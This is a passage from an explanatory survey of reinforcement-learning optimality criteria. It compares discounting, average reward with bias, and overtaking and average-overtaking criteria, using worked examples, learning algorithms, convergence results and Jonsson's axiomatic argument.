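|---|---|
| Play forever | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 3.00 |
| Play today, then work forever | 3.20 |
| Play today and tomorrow, then work forever | 3.18 |

The agent plays today and plans to work from tomorrow. Seen from today, playing tomorrow is worth 0.25 and working tomorrow is worth 0.27. But when tomorrow comes, playing is worth 0.5 and working is worth 0.3, just as they were today, so the agent plays again. It does this every day and ends up with the worst plan in the table.

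Pitis proves that no choice of weights avoids the problem in general. Suppose the combined preference satisfies the expected-utility axioms and is indifferent between two options whenever both objectives are. A theorem of the economist John Harsanyi then implies that its value is a weighted sum of the two objectives' values. A step of delay multiplies differences in play value by 0.5 and differences in work value by 0.9. Dynamic consistency requires a single multiplier for the combined value, but that multiplier would have to be 0.5 for options that differ only in play and 0.9 for options that differ only in work.

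The agent can avoid this conflict by keeping track of the past. If the weight on play relative to work falls by a factor of 5/9 each day, the agent plays once and then works, as planned. Its rewards then depend on more than the current state and action. Pitis gives a method for this that needs one extra parameter per objective. The conflict arises only when the discount factors differ. If both came from the same risk of the process ending, they would be equal and a simple sum would work.

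### Measuring the discount factor

If γ stands for a risk or a preference, its value can be measured. An engineer can count breakdowns, an accountant can look up an interest rate, and a person can say which holiday they would rather delay. For yearly decisions, an interest rate of 5% gives γ ≈ 0.952.

If the discount factor γ is the probability that an agent survives each step, then γ for an agent that acts quickly will be much closer to 1 than the values in common use. For a robot that acts ten times a second, a γ of 0.99 implies a breakdown every ten seconds on average. A robot that runs for 1,000 hours between breakdowns has an effective horizon of 36 million steps, and value iteration could need about 250 million sweeps to cut its error a thousandfold. Small errors in γ also matter. Pitis notes that raising it from 0.990 to 0.991 increases the value of a constant reward stream by more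 than 10%.

If the discount factor has to reflect real risk or preference, discounting therefore loses much of its practical advantage in such cases. Making learning work may be a good practical reason to train this robot with γ = 0.99, but neither the robot's breakdowns nor a 5% interest rate justifies that number.

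## The case for ranking policies by average reward

When neither risk nor time preference supplies a discount factor, we can rank policies by their long-run average reward per step. Every step then has equal weight, and no one has to choose γ. *On Convergence of Average-Reward Q-Learning in Weakly Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (Wan, Yu and Sutton, 2024) lists applications in airline revenue management, mobile health and recommender systems.

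### Gain and bias

A policy's average reward from a given state, or gain, is the limit of

(1/T) × (expected total reward over the first T steps)

as T grows. Two policies with the same gain can still differ by a finite amount, which the bias measures. The bias of a state is the expected total of r − g over all steps, where r is the reward at each step and g is the gain. It tells us how much more or less the agent collects by starting there than it would if it earned exactly g every time. If the running total of r − g oscillates forever, the bias is the long-run average of those running totals.

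Suppose there are two states, A and B. In A, the agent can stay and earn 1, or move to B and earn 0. In B, it can only stay, earning 2 each time. An agent that starts in A and moves at once receives 0, 2, 2, 2, …, so its gain is 2. Subtracting 2 from each reward leaves −2, 0, 0, 0, …, so the bias of A is −2. The bias of B is 0.

The optimality equation from earlier, in which h(s) is the bias of state s, ties the two quantities together:

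g + h(s) = max over a of [r(s,a) + expected h(next state)]

In B, both sides equal 2. In A, the left side is 2 − 2 = 0. On the right, moving gives 0 + 0 = 0 and staying gives 1 − 2 = −1, so moving is optimal and the equation holds.

A discounting agent in A compares 1/(1−γ) for staying forever with 2γ/(1−γ) for moving, so it moves only if γ exceeds 0.5. The value of moving equals 2/(1−γ) − 2, which is g/(1−γ) + h(A). Dewanto and Gallagher give the general formula, which goes back to Blackwell: a policy's discounted value is g/(1−γ) + h plus a remainder that vanishes as γ approaches 1. A fixed γ therefore trades g against h at a rate of roughly 1/(1−γ). At γ = 0.9, an extra 1 per step is worth about as much as a one-off reward of 10. Under the average reward criterion, no one-off reward can make up for a lower gain.

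### Learning without knowing the average

An agent that learns from experience knows neither g nor h. Schwartz's R-learning estimates both. It keeps a table of action values Q(s,a), which play the role of the bias for each action, and a single number ρ, its estimate of the average. Shtossel, Shaham and colleagues (2026), in *A Harmonic Mean Formulation of Average Reward Reinforcement Learning in SMDPs*, describe the updates. After the agent takes action a in state s, receives r and arrives in s′, the algorithm does the following:

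1. It subtracts the estimated average from the reward, which gives r − ρ.
2. It updates the action value: Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r − ρ + max Q(s′,·) − Q(s,a)].
3. If the action was the one with the highest estimated value, it updates the average: ρ ← ρ + β[r + max Q(s′,·) − max Q(s,·) − ρ].

Here α and β are small step sizes, and max Q(s,·) is the highest action value in state s. In the two-state example, the correct ρ is 2, and the correct action values are 0 for staying in B, −2 for moving from A and −3 for staying in A. Staying in A has a value of −3 because an agent that stays once and then moves receives 1, 0, 2, 2, …. This totals 3 less than receiving 2 on every step. With these values, all the bracketed terms are zero, so learning stops.

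The third step updates ρ with the reward plus the change in state value. Moving from A to B gives a reward of 0, which would lower ρ below 2 if averaged in directly. But the move also raises the state's value from −2 to 0, so the sum is 0 + 0 − (−2) = 2 and ρ stays at 2. If the agent stays in A to explore, the sum is 1 + (−2) − (−2) = 1, which would lower ρ below the best policy's average reward. R-learning therefore skips the third step after exploratory actions.

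R-learning has two step sizes to tune, and it was introduced without a proof that it converges. Wan, Naik and Sutton (2020), in *Learning and Planning in Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, identify relative value iteration (RVI) Q-learning, which Abounadi, Bertsekas and Borkar developed around 2000, as the most important earlier algorithm of this kind. RVI Q-learning drops the third step and subtracts a number computed from the table, such as the value of one chosen state–action pair. This works because the optimality equation determines the values only up to an added constant, so we can add 2 to every value in the table above and still have a solution. If staying in B is the reference pair, the algorithm converges to that solution, in which the reference value equals the average reward, 2.

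The choice of reference pair matters, because learning can be slow if the agent rarely visits it. In a maze, the pairs that a good agent visits often are those on the shortest paths, so choosing well nearly amounts to knowing the answer. Wan and his co-authors therefore go back to a separate estimate ρ in their Differential Q-learning, but they update it with the same error as the action value:

δ = r − ρ + max Q(s′,·) − Q(s,a)

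Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + αδ

ρ ← ρ + ηαδ

where η is a positive constant. The error now contains the value of the action taken, where R-learning's third step has the value of the best action. If the agent stays in A as an experiment, δ is 1 − 2 + (−2) − (−3) = 0, so ρ stays at 2 and exploratory steps no longer need special treatment. Also, ρ always changes by η times the change in the table, so it equals η times the sum of all action values plus a constant. Differential Q-learning is therefore a form of RVI Q-learning with that sum as its reference, and the convergence proof builds on this fact.

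### Choosing among policies the agent can represent

Naik and colleagues also favour average reward because comparing policies by their discounted value in each state only partly orders them, so there may be no best policy among those the agent can represent.

Suppose a machine alternates between day and night shifts. Setting 1 earns 20 by day and nothing by night. Setting 2 earns nothing by day and 19 by night. A controller with a clock would use setting 1 by day and setting 2 by night, which is best for every γ, whichever shift comes first. A controller without a clock has to behave the same way on both shifts.

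| Policy | Value at γ = 0.9, starting by day | Value at γ = 0.9, starting by night | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always setting 1 | 105.3 | 94.7 | 10 |
| Always setting 2 | 90 | 100 | 9.5 |

Setting 1 is better if the machine starts by day, and setting 2 is better if it starts by night. Choosing a setting at random on each shift gives values between those in the table, so no random mix is best from both starting points either. At γ = 0.9, therefore, no policy this controller can represent is best under the state-by-state definition. Ranking by average reward does give a best policy, setting 1, which averages 10 compared with 9.5 for setting 2. A discount factor above 0.95 would also favour setting 1 from both starting points, but the value needed differs from problem to problem.

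Naik and colleagues think this situation is normal. The world has too many states to list in a table, so a useful agent has to generalise across similar states, and it usually won't be able to attain the policy that is best from every state.

### Why weighting by visits removes the discount factor

One way to turn discounted values into a single number is to average them over states. Naik and colleagues show that if the average weights each state by how often the policy visits it, the result is the policy's average reward times a constant, for any γ.

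Let d(s) be the long-run fraction of time that the policy spends in state s, and let v(s) be its discounted value there. The discounted value satisfies

v(s) = r(s) + γ × Σ p(s′|s) v(s′).

Multiply both sides by d(s) and add up over all states. The left side becomes the weighted average of the discounted values, which we can call W. The reward terms add up to Σ d(s) r(s), which is the gain g. In the last term, each v(s′) has the weight Σ d(s) p(s′|s), the long-run fraction of steps on which the agent arrives in s′. Arriving in s′ and being in s′ are equally frequent in the long run, so this weight is d(s′), and the last term is γW. Therefore W = g + γW, and

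W = g/(1−γ).

The machine spends half its time on each shift. For setting 1, the discounted values of 105.3 and 94.7 average 100, which is 10/(1−0.9). For setting 2, 90 and 100 average 95, which is 9.5/(1−0.9). If the starting state is drawn at random from the policy's long-run distribution, the expected reward at every step is the average reward g, so discounting only multiplies g by the sum of the weights. This also holds for any other weights that depend only on time and have a finite sum.

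A discounted algorithm does not necessarily maximise average reward, because the weights d(s) change with the policy. In the two-state example, an agent that starts in A and stays spends all its time there, where its value is 1/(1−γ). An agent that moves spends all its time in B in the long run, where its value is 2/(1−γ). The weighted objective is therefore higher for moving, even at γ = 0.1. But an ordinary discounted algorithm compares both choices from A, where at γ = 0.1 staying is worth 1.11 and moving only 0.22. Naik and colleagues conclude that γ is a harmless tuning parameter only if the algorithm maximises the weighted average.

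### Fixing the starting state

A defender of discounting can reply that a distribution over starting states also gives each policy a single number. If the machine always starts at night, setting 2 is unambiguously the best policy without a clock at γ = 0.9.

Naik and colleagues accept that this gives an objective but think it is the wrong one for a continuing task, because it gives too much importance to the early part of the agent's life. The agent may never return to its starting states, and the states it meets later may look nothing like them. Choosing some other fixed set of weights does not help much, because someone has to give the agent the weights, and it then solves a different problem from the one it faces. The natural fixes are to weight states by how often the agent visits them or to let γ approach 1, and both result in ranking policies by average reward.

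This answer is convincing when γ is artificial. If the machine runs for years, its first shift should not decide how it operates. But if the machine has a real 10% chance of breaking down for good after each shift, it will run for only ten shifts on average, and the first one should get the extra weight. The answer also shows that the claim in the title of the 2019 paper, *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, is true only under the state-by-state definition.

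Average reward can also depend on the starting state, as it did in the two buildings with no passage between them. Wan and colleagues (2020) rule this out by assuming that the agent can get from any state to any other. That assumption is not enough when the agent can represent only some policies. Suppose we add a way back from B to A that pays 0, and the agent cannot tell A and B apart. If it always stays, its gain is 1 from A and 2 from B. If it stays with probability 0.99 and otherwise moves, it spends half its time in each state, and its gain is about 1.49 from both. The second policy is better from A but worse from B, so average reward only partly orders policies too. Naik and colleagues avoid this by assuming that each policy has the same long-run distribution from every starting state. They call the conditions mild, but an agent that can stay put can violate them.

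### What the average leaves out

Adding a finite amount to a policy's total reward does not change its long-run average. The corridor robot from earlier receives a total reward of −15 on the way to its goal and nothing afterwards. If it first pushes against the wall a hundred times, its total is −115. Both policies have an average reward of 0. Pushing forever ranks lower, with an average of −1 per step, but a prompt robot and a slow one rank the same. Dewanto and Gallagher note that this affects every episodic task modelled as an endless stay in a final state with no rewards, because all policies then have an average reward of 0.

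Using the bias to break ties fixes the corridor example, since a hundred wasted pushes lower the bias by 100, but some ties remain. Dewanto and Gallagher give a small example in which two routes to a final state both earn 2 in total, so they tie on gain and bias, and only a finer criterion separates them.

The average may also fail to exist. Suppose rewards of 1 and 0 come in alternating blocks, each twice as long as the last: one 1, two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s and so on. The running average swings between about 1/3 and 2/3 forever. Wan and colleagues (2024) therefore define the average as the lowest level the running average keeps returning to, which is 1/3 here. This problem matters little in a finite MDP, because an agent that cares only about the average has no reason to use a policy whose average never settles. Every stationary policy's average converges, and the best stationary policy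 does at least as well as the highest level that any other policy's average keeps reaching.

A more serious difficulty is that solutions of the optimality equation can differ by more than a constant. One example in the 2024 paper amounts to two rooms in which staying pays 1 and moving to the other room pays 0. The best average reward is 1. The equation holds if staying is at least as good as moving in both rooms, which is true whenever the two values of h differ by at most 1. So h can be 0 in both rooms, or 0 in the first and 0.7 in the second.

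All these solutions lead to policies with the best average, but not always to the best policy. If h is 0 in the first room and 1 in the second, staying in the first room and moving out of it score equally well under the equation. But moving earns 0, 1, 1, 1, … instead of 1, 1, 1, 1, …, a one-off loss of 1. With the true bias, which is 0 in both rooms, staying would score higher. So a learner can solve the equation without finding the values it needs to break ties. Wan and colleagues say that such problems are common in practice. They arise whenever the agent can do equally well in separate regions but loses reward by travelling between them.

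### Convergence

The theory of average-reward learning has improved a great deal since 2002, mainly for agents that store a separate value for every state and action.

Much of the progress has come from relaxing the conditions on the problem. The original proof for RVI Q-learning covered unichain problems, and the robot's building is not one if the robot can always stay put. Wan and colleagues (2024) extended the proof to weakly communicating problems, in which the agent can get from any state to any other under some policy, except for states that it eventually leaves for good under every policy. The building qualifies because the robot can move between rooms, even if some policies keep it in one room.

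*Average-reward reinforcement learning in semi-Markov decision processes via relative value iteration* (Yu, Wan and Sutton, 2025) reports that the earlier proofs had gaps. The original paper relied on an unproved assertion, and later papers, including the one that introduced Differential Q-learning, contained incorrect arguments. The companion paper, *Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation with Applications to Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2024), supplies the missing results. Yu and her co-authors also show that, with suitable step sizes, the estimates converge to a single solution, which depends on the agent's experience during learning. They add that Yu and Heidt have since used these results to build algorithms for general multichain problems.

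Discounted Q-learning remains easier to use correctly than RVI Q-learning. To converge, it needs suitable step sizes and must update every state–action pair infinitely often. The convergence proofs for RVI Q-learning also require the agent to update all pairs at comparable rates, spread evenly over time.

For planning with known probabilities, Mustafin, Sheng and Baumann (2025), in *Revisiting Value Iteration*, prove that value iteration can converge geometrically without discounting, meaning that the error shrinks by at least a constant factor over a fixed number of sweeps. They assume that the optimal policy is unique and unichain, and they measure error by its span, the largest entry minus the smallest, which ignores the free constant. The result cannot cover strictly periodic problems, such as the robot that alternates between two rooms. With discounting, the same analysis gives a faster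 rate than the classical bound of γ.

### How much data the agent needs

Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, compare the two criteria most directly. They assume a simulator that the learner can query about any state and action, with the number of queries for each fixed in advance. Suppose there are S states and A actions, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and H is the span of the optimal bias, assumed to be at least 1. Finding a policy whose average is within ε of the best then takes on the order of

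S × A × H / ε²

samples, times a logarithmic factor. No method of this kind can do better over all such problems by more than a constant factor.

For discounted reward, the corresponding number is S × A / ((1−γ)³ε²), but here ε is the error in the discounted total, which can be as large as 1/(1−γ). If we multiply the total by 1−γ, ε becomes an error per step and the number becomes S × A / ((1−γ)ε²). The average-reward formula has the same form, with H in place of the effective horizon 1/(1−γ), so by this measure average reward is no harder to learn than discounted reward.

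The method that achieves the first number nevertheless uses a discount factor. It estimates the transition probabilities and solves the estimated problem with an effective horizon of √(nH/L), where n is the number of samples per state–action pair and L is a logarithmic term. With n = 10,000, H = 10 and L = 10, the horizon is 100 steps and γ is 0.99. With more data, the method would use a higher γ, so this γ is only a setting of the method. Zurek and Chen show that solving the estimated problem without discounting also works and does not require knowing H. The number of samples needed then depends on the diameter, which is the time the quickest policy takes to travel between the two states that are furthest apart. The diameter is never smaller than the span of the bias and can be much larger.

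An agent that has to earn rewards while it learns can lose reward if it doesn't know H. *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* (2026) illustrates this with two problems that look alike at first. In one, a second state gives a reward of 1 per step forever, but only after a long delay. In the other, the second state has no lasting benefit, and the agent should stay where it earns 1/2. An agent that knows H is small can rule out the first problem and stop exploring. Without knowing this, any algorithm that performs optimally when H is large has to explore for longer, losing reward on the order of H² × S × A. Average reward removes γ from the goal, but the learner is still uncertain about how far ahead its actions matter.

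These results use a model of the environment or aim at the best possible method. The guarantees for simple Q-learning are more recent. In *Achieving ε⁻² Dependence for Average-Reward Q-Learning with a New Contraction Principle*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) pretend that the agent stays in its current state half the time, the same trick that fixed the alternating robot. They assume that some state is reachable from everywhere under every policy, and show that each update is then a contraction under a distance measure suited to the problem. In *Sample Complexity of Average-Reward Q-Learning*, Jiao, Woo and colleagues (2026) instead run ordinary Q-learning with a discount factor that changes during learning, and need only assume that the problem is weakly communicating.

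In *O(1/n) Convergence Rate for RVI Q-Learning*, Kar, Chandak and colleagues (2026) control the error without using a contraction. They prove that if an update would barely change the table, some exact solution must be close by. This is enough even when there are many solutions.

| Q-learning result | Samples grow in proportion to | Effect of cutting the error tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier bounds listed by Chen and colleagues, with no contraction assumed | 1/ε⁶ or 1/ε⁹ | a million or a billion times as many |
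| Jiao and colleagues | 1/ε⁵ | 100,000 times as many |
| Chen and colleagues | 1/ε² | 100 times as many |
| Kar and colleagues | 1/ε | 10 times as many |

The last row can improve on Zurek and Chen's 1/ε² because it describes one fixed problem at a time. A finite problem has finitely many deterministic stationary policies, so each is either optimal or worse than optimal by at least some fixed gap, and a learner whose error falls below that gap has no error left. The constants are enormous, though. If the diameter is 10 and the gap is 0.1, the bound of Kar and colleagues contains a factor of at least 341⁶, or about 10¹⁵. If the agent may need 10 steps on average to reach the common state, Chen and colleagues' contraction factor is about 0.99999, as weak as a discount factor with an effective horizon of more than 100,000 steps. The exponents in the table show progress, but these guarantees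 are too loose for estimating how long to train.

Evaluating a fixed policy is easier than finding the best one, and for evaluation the gap between average-reward and discounted methods has narrowed further. *Bridging the Gap Between Average and Discounted TD Learning* (Tian, Paschalidis and colleagues, 2026) removes the free constant by requiring the values to average zero over the states the policy visits. The method converges to the same solution regardless of chance. Its running time grows with the square of a measure of the problem's difficulty, as in the discounted case, whereas most comparable methods had needed the fourth power. It also works when values are weighted sums of features. The main version needs two independent runs of the process because it multiplies two estimates whose errors must be unrelated.

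Finding good policies with approximate values is much less settled. Wan and colleagues (2024) warn that RVI Q-learning may lose its convergence guarantees when it no longer uses a table. Actor–critic methods, which adjust a policy directly using estimated values, work better with approximation but need stricter conditions on the problem. Theory is therefore weakest in the case Naik and colleagues base their argument on, where an agent must choose among the policies it can represent.

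## The case for comparing running totals instead of final sums

Average reward does not reflect any finite lead that one stream has over another. For example, the running total of 5, 2, 2, … is 3 higher than that of 2, 2, 2, … after every step, but the two streams have the same average. Criteria that use the difference between running totals can count this lead without a discount factor.

### Ramsey's shortfall from Bliss

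The idea goes back to the economics of saving. Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, asked how much of its income a nation should save if the nation lasts forever. He called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and would not do it, so total enjoyment could be infinite under many plans. But he assumed that the rate of enjoyment has an upper limit, B, which he named Bliss. For each plan he added up the amounts by which enjoyment falls short of B, and looked for the plan with the smallest sum.

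Suppose Bliss is 8 per year. A plan that gives 5, 8, 8, 8, … has a total shortfall of 3, and a plan that gives 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, … has a total shortfall of 4. The first plan is therefore better by 1. Its running total is also ahead by 1 in the third year, at 21 to 20, and stays ahead by 1 in every later year.

This approach leads to a simple rule for saving, and Ramsey credits John Maynard Keynes with a short derivation of it. Suppose the nation saves z pounds a year. If it saves one pound less, it can enjoy that pound now, but it needs an extra 1/z of a year to become as rich as it would have been. The whole approach to Bliss comes later by that much, which costs 1/z times the gap between Bliss and present enjoyment. Under the best plan the cost equals the benefit, so

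yearly saving × enjoyment from an extra pound spent = B − present enjoyment.

In Ramsey's illustration, a family has £500 a year and Bliss is 8. Spending £200 gives an enjoyment of 3, and spending one more pound would add about 1/60. Saving the other £300 satisfies the rule, because 300 × 1/60 = 5, which equals the gap between Bliss and the family's enjoyment (8 − 3). Ramsey admitted that this rate of saving is far higher than anyone would normally suggest.

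The method works only if some plan has a finite shortfall. The economist Chakravarty pointed out in 1962 that such a plan may not exist (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics*, 2019). For example, the stream 2, 0, 2, 0, … falls short of 2 by an infinite total. The bias in average-reward theory comes from a similar subtraction, but with each policy's own average instead of the single B that Ramsey used for every plan.

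### Overtaking

Ramsey's B cancels when we subtract one plan's shortfall from another's, so we can compare the plans directly. Take two streams u and v, count steps from 1, and write D_T for u's lead after T steps:

D_T = (u₁ − v₁) + (u₂ − v₂) + … + (u_T − v_T)

In 1965, Carl Christian von Weizsäcker proposed that u is at least as good as v if its lead is never negative from some step on. David Gale's version of 1967 is slightly more lenient:

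lim inf D_T ≥ 0 as T → ∞

The lim inf is the lowest level that D_T keeps returning to or approaching. Under Gale's version, u can be behind at every step, as long as the gap shrinks to zero.

*The limit of discounted utilitarianism* (Jonsson and Voorneveld, 2018) shows where the two versions differ. Delaying the stream 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … by one step puts a 0 in front. Both streams add up to 1, but the original has the larger running total after every step, by 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8 and so on. Von Weizsäcker's rule ranks the original strictly higher, while Gale's treats the two as equal. Bowling and colleagues use von Weizsäcker's rule for their undiscounted case, and Jonsson uses Gale's formula as the definition of overtaking.

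A policy is overtaking optimal if, from every starting state, its stream is at least as good as that of every other policy. In the workshop example, the new machine is the better choice under this criterion, and would be even if installation took a million steps.

In *Treating the Future Equally*, Cai and Nitta show how to find overtaking optimal plans in growth models like Ramsey's. They solve the undiscounted problem with a deadline, then keep moving the deadline later. They prove that, under two conditions on the model, the resulting plans converge to an overtaking optimal plan.

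### When neither stream stays ahead

Overtaking can fail in a very small problem. Jonsson adapts an example from Denardo and Miller's *An Optimality Condition for Discrete Dynamic Programming with no Discounting* (1968). An agent starts in state 1 and has one real choice. It can take a reward of 2 and go to state 2, or take a reward of c and go to state 3. After that it alternates between states 2 and 3 whatever it does, earning 0 each time it leaves state 2 and 2 each time it leaves state 3. The two streams are

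u = 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, …

v = c, 2, 0, 2, 0, …

u's lead over v is 2 − c after one step and −c after two, and it alternates between these values forever. With c = 0.5, for example, u is ahead by 1.5 after every odd step and behind by 0.5 after every even one. If c is 0 or less, u overtakes v, and if c is 2 or more, v overtakes u. For any c in between, each stream repeatedly falls behind the other by a fixed amount, so neither is at least as good as the other and no policy is overtaking optimal. This MDP is deterministic, but Jonsson notes that the same failure can occur among stationary policies in problems where chance keeps the agent moving among all the states.

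Many economists use a weaker standard, under which a policy is acceptable if no other policy strictly overtakes it. Both choices are then acceptable for every c between 0 and 2. The agent may make either choice, but the standard offers little guidance, because it gives the same result for c = 0.01 and c = 1.99.

Even the weaker standard fails in a problem that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Gale. Suppose someone has a cake of size 1 that never spoils or grows, and eating an amount x in one day gives them √x units of enjoyment. Spreading the cake evenly over N days gives √(1/N) per day and therefore √N in total, which is 2 for four days, 10 for a hundred days and 100 for ten thousand. The hundred-day plan's running total equals the four-day plan's on day 20 and exceeds it from then on.

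No plan is best. If a plan allots different amounts to two days, evening them out raises the total, because the square root rises more slowly as the amount grows. Once both days have passed, the new plan's running total stays ahead by a fixed amount. The only plan that cannot be improved this way allots the same amount to every day. With one cake and endless days, that amount must be zero, which makes it the worst plan.

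Moving a deadline into the future does not help. With T days, the best plan eats 1/T of the cake each day, and as T grows these plans converge to never eating. Cai and Nitta's two conditions must therefore exclude this case. Discounting does give a best plan for any fixed γ, which eats a fraction 1 − γ² of the remaining cake each day. This fraction is 19% at γ = 0.9 and about 2% at γ = 0.99, and as γ approaches 1 these plans also converge to never eating.

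Hutter's agent, which always waits for a larger payment, has the same trouble for a similar reason. The state has to include how much cake remains, which can take infinitely many values. If the cake consisted of 100 indivisible crumbs, the problem would be a finite MDP, and eating one crumb a day would be optimal.

### Averaging the lead

The alternating streams have a remedy, because a lead that swings between two values still has an average. Arthur Veinott proposed in 1966 to rank u at least as high as v if

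lim inf (D₁ + D₂ + … + D_T)/T ≥ 0 as T → ∞.

This is the average overtaking criterion. In Jonsson's example, the lead is 2 − c half the time and −c the other half, so its average is 1 − c. The agent should choose u if c is below 1 and v if c is above 1.

Blackwell (1962), in *Discrete Dynamic Programming*, had already taken another route, through the limit of discounted problems, which he thought simpler than Howard's method. Under the resulting criterion, 0-discount optimality, u ranks at least as high as v if

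lim inf Σ γᵗ(u_t − v_t) ≥ 0 as γ → 1

In the example, the differences are 2 − c, −2, 2, −2 and so on. If the first difference has weight 1, the discounted sum is 2/(1+γ) − c, which approaches 1 − c as γ approaches 1. (Starting with a weight of γ gives the same limit.) Both repairs therefore give the same answer. If γ is only a device for making the sum converge, a fixed γ of 0.9 would wrongly favour u when c is 1.02, because the sum would be about 1.05 − c.

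| Criterion | c = 0.5 | c = 1 | c = 1.5 | c = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | unranked | unranked | unranked | v |
| Average overtaking, 0-discount optimality | u | tie | v | v |
| Discounting with γ = 0.9 | u | u | v | v |
| Average reward | tie | tie | tie | tie |

The turning point is at c = 1 because v is the stream u delayed by one step, with c inserted at the front. The delay alone lowers the agent's running total by 2 just after a reward in u and by 0 otherwise. The average loss is 1, so an initial reward of 1 makes up for it.

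The number 1 − c is also the difference between the bias of u, which is 1/2, and the bias of v, which is c − 1/2. Average overtaking ranks stationary policies in a finite MDP first by average reward and then by bias, so some authors call the 0-discount criterion "bias optimality".

Every finite MDP has an optimal policy under each criterion. Denardo and Miller confirmed Veinott's conjecture that some stationary policy is always optimal under his criterion. Finding one is practical when the transition probabilities are known. *Computing a Bias-Optimal Policy in a Discrete-Time Markov Decision Problem* splits the task into three simple MDPs, each solvable by linear programming or policy iteration.

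The two criteria choose the same policies in finite MDPs, but Flynn (1976), in *Conditions for the Equivalence of Optimality Criteria in Dynamic Programming*, shows that they can choose different ones when there are infinitely many states. A policy that is optimal under either criterion may then fail even to maximise the long-run average.

Jonsson and Voorneveld use an example from earlier work to show that average overtaking and 0-discount optimality can give different results. A stream alternates between rewards of 1 and −1, with longer and longer waits between them. For every whole number k, its running total is 0 from step k! until just before step 2·k!, and it is 1 the rest of the time (k! is 1 × 2 × … × k). The average of the running totals repeatedly drops towards 1/2, while the discounted sum never drops below about 3/4 once γ is close to 1. Compared with a single reward of 0.6, the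 stream ranks higher under 0-discount optimality, but average overtaking cannot rank the two. If the single reward is between 3/4 and 1, neither criterion can rank them. No stationary policy in a finite MDP could produce this stream, because the agent would have to count ever longer waits.

### Five conditions on a ranking

One could object that averaging the lead is an arbitrary patch, chosen because it produces an answer. Jonsson replies by starting from conditions that a ranking of bounded streams should satisfy and deriving the average from them. There are five:

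- **Improvement:** if u is never worse than v and somewhere better, u ranks strictly higher.
- **Swapping:** exchanging two rewards within a stream leaves it exactly as good as before.
- **Cutting off:** if u beats v whenever we replace all rewards after step n with zeros, for every large enough n, then u is at least as good as v.
- **Same start:** putting the same reward in front of both streams does not change their order.
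- **Adding:** adding the same third stream to both, step by step, does not change their order.

Discounting violates only the swapping condition, because moving a reward to a later step reduces its value. Average reward violates only the improvement condition. Overtaking, average overtaking and 0-discount optimality satisfy all five conditions.

The same-start condition is Koopmans's stationarity. Jonsson gives an example of a rule that violates it by comparing running totals only after every second step. Under this rule, 1, 0, 1, 0, … ties with 0, 1, 0, 1, … because their totals are equal at every even step. If both streams begin with an extra 0, the first is ahead by 1 at every even step, so the tie disappears although nothing relevant has changed.

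The adding condition excludes rules that give extra weight to large rewards. If we ranked streams by the sum of their cubed rewards, (3, 0) would rank above (2, 2), with 27 against 16. But if we add 1 to the second reward in each stream, (3, 1) ranks below (2, 3), with 28 against 35. The condition is reasonable when rewards are already on a scale where equal amounts matter equally, but someone who cares about how evenly rewards are spread might reject it.

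Jonsson's first theorem applies to any ranking that satisfies all five conditions. If a policy is optimal under such a ranking among the stationary policies of a finite MDP, it is also average-overtaking optimal among them. The theorem does not guarantee that an optimal policy exists. For example, overtaking satisfies the conditions, but no policy is optimal under it when c is between 0 and 2.

### Why the conditions lead to the average

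The proof turns a comparison of two streams into a comparison of one sequence with a delayed copy of itself. Let D be the sequence D₁, D₂, D₃, …, where Dₙ is u's lead over v in running total after n steps, and let (0, D) be the same sequence delayed one step by a 0 in front. The difference between the rewards at each step is the change in the lead, so u − v equals D − (0, D). Under the adding condition, only the difference between two streams affects their ranking, so u is at least as good as v exactly when D is at least as good as (0, D).

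In the alternating example, D is the sequence a, b, a, b, …, where a = 2 − c and b = −c. Suppose some ranking satisfies the conditions and puts u at least as high as v.

1. D is then at least as good as (0, D).
2. If we put a 0 in front of both, (0, D) is at least as good as (0, 0, D). So D is at least as good as (0, 0, D).
3. D and (0, 0, D) are identical from the third step on. Subtracting the identical part leaves a, b, 0, 0, …, which must be at least as good as zero forever.
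4. By the swapping and adding conditions, we can move b to the first step without changing the value. So a + b, 0, 0, … is at least as good as zero forever.
5. By the improvement condition, a + b cannot be negative.

Since a + b = 2 − 2c, this means c is at most 1. The same argument with the streams swapped shows that a ranking can put v at least as high as u only if c is at least 1. Any ranking that satisfies the conditions must therefore agree with average overtaking or leave the pair unranked, except possibly when c is exactly 1.

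In a finite MDP, the expected rewards from a stationary policy may not be periodic from the start, but they approach a repeating pattern at a geometric rate, so their departures from it add up to a finite amount. If two such streams have the same average reward, the lead of one over the other also settles into a repeating pattern, and the average over one cycle of that pattern is the lead's long-run average. Jonsson's proof uses the cutting-off condition to deal with the settling-in phase. If the average rewards differ, the lead of the stream with the higher average grows without limit, and the conditions require that stream to rank higher.

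This also explains why average overtaking can compare any two streams from stationary policies in a finite MDP. The stream with the higher average reward ranks higher, and if the average rewards are equal, the average lead exists and its sign determines the ranking.

### Paying for a delay

Jonsson gives two ways to single out average overtaking exactly on these streams. One adds two conditions to the five. The ranking must compare every pair of streams from stationary policies, and it must not change abruptly when the streams change very slightly. He concedes that he added these conditions out of necessity, not for any ethical or economic reason.

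The other way needs only the improvement and adding conditions, plus Jonsson and Voorneveld's compensation principle. This principle requires a stream to be exactly as good as the same stream delayed by one step with its average reward in front. For example, 2, 0, 2, 0, … must be exactly as good as 1, 2, 0, 2, 0, …. If D has average a, then D is exactly as good as (a, D), which differs from (0, D) only in its first entry. So D is at least as good as (0, D) exactly when a is zero or more.

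The case for this principle is good but not conclusive. The five numbered steps, with small changes, show that if any reward c makes up for delaying a repeating stream, c must equal the stream's average. They do not show that such a reward exists, and under overtaking none does for 2, 0, 2, 0, …. A defender of overtaking can consistently hold that this stream and its delayed version are incomparable for every c between 0 and 2, but that is of little use to an agent that has to choose one of them.

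Jonsson could not determine whether the first theorem still holds in finite MDPs when policies may change over time. It fails in infinite MDPs, because 0-discount optimality satisfies the theorem's conditions, and a policy can be optimal under that criterion but not under average overtaking.

### Future generations

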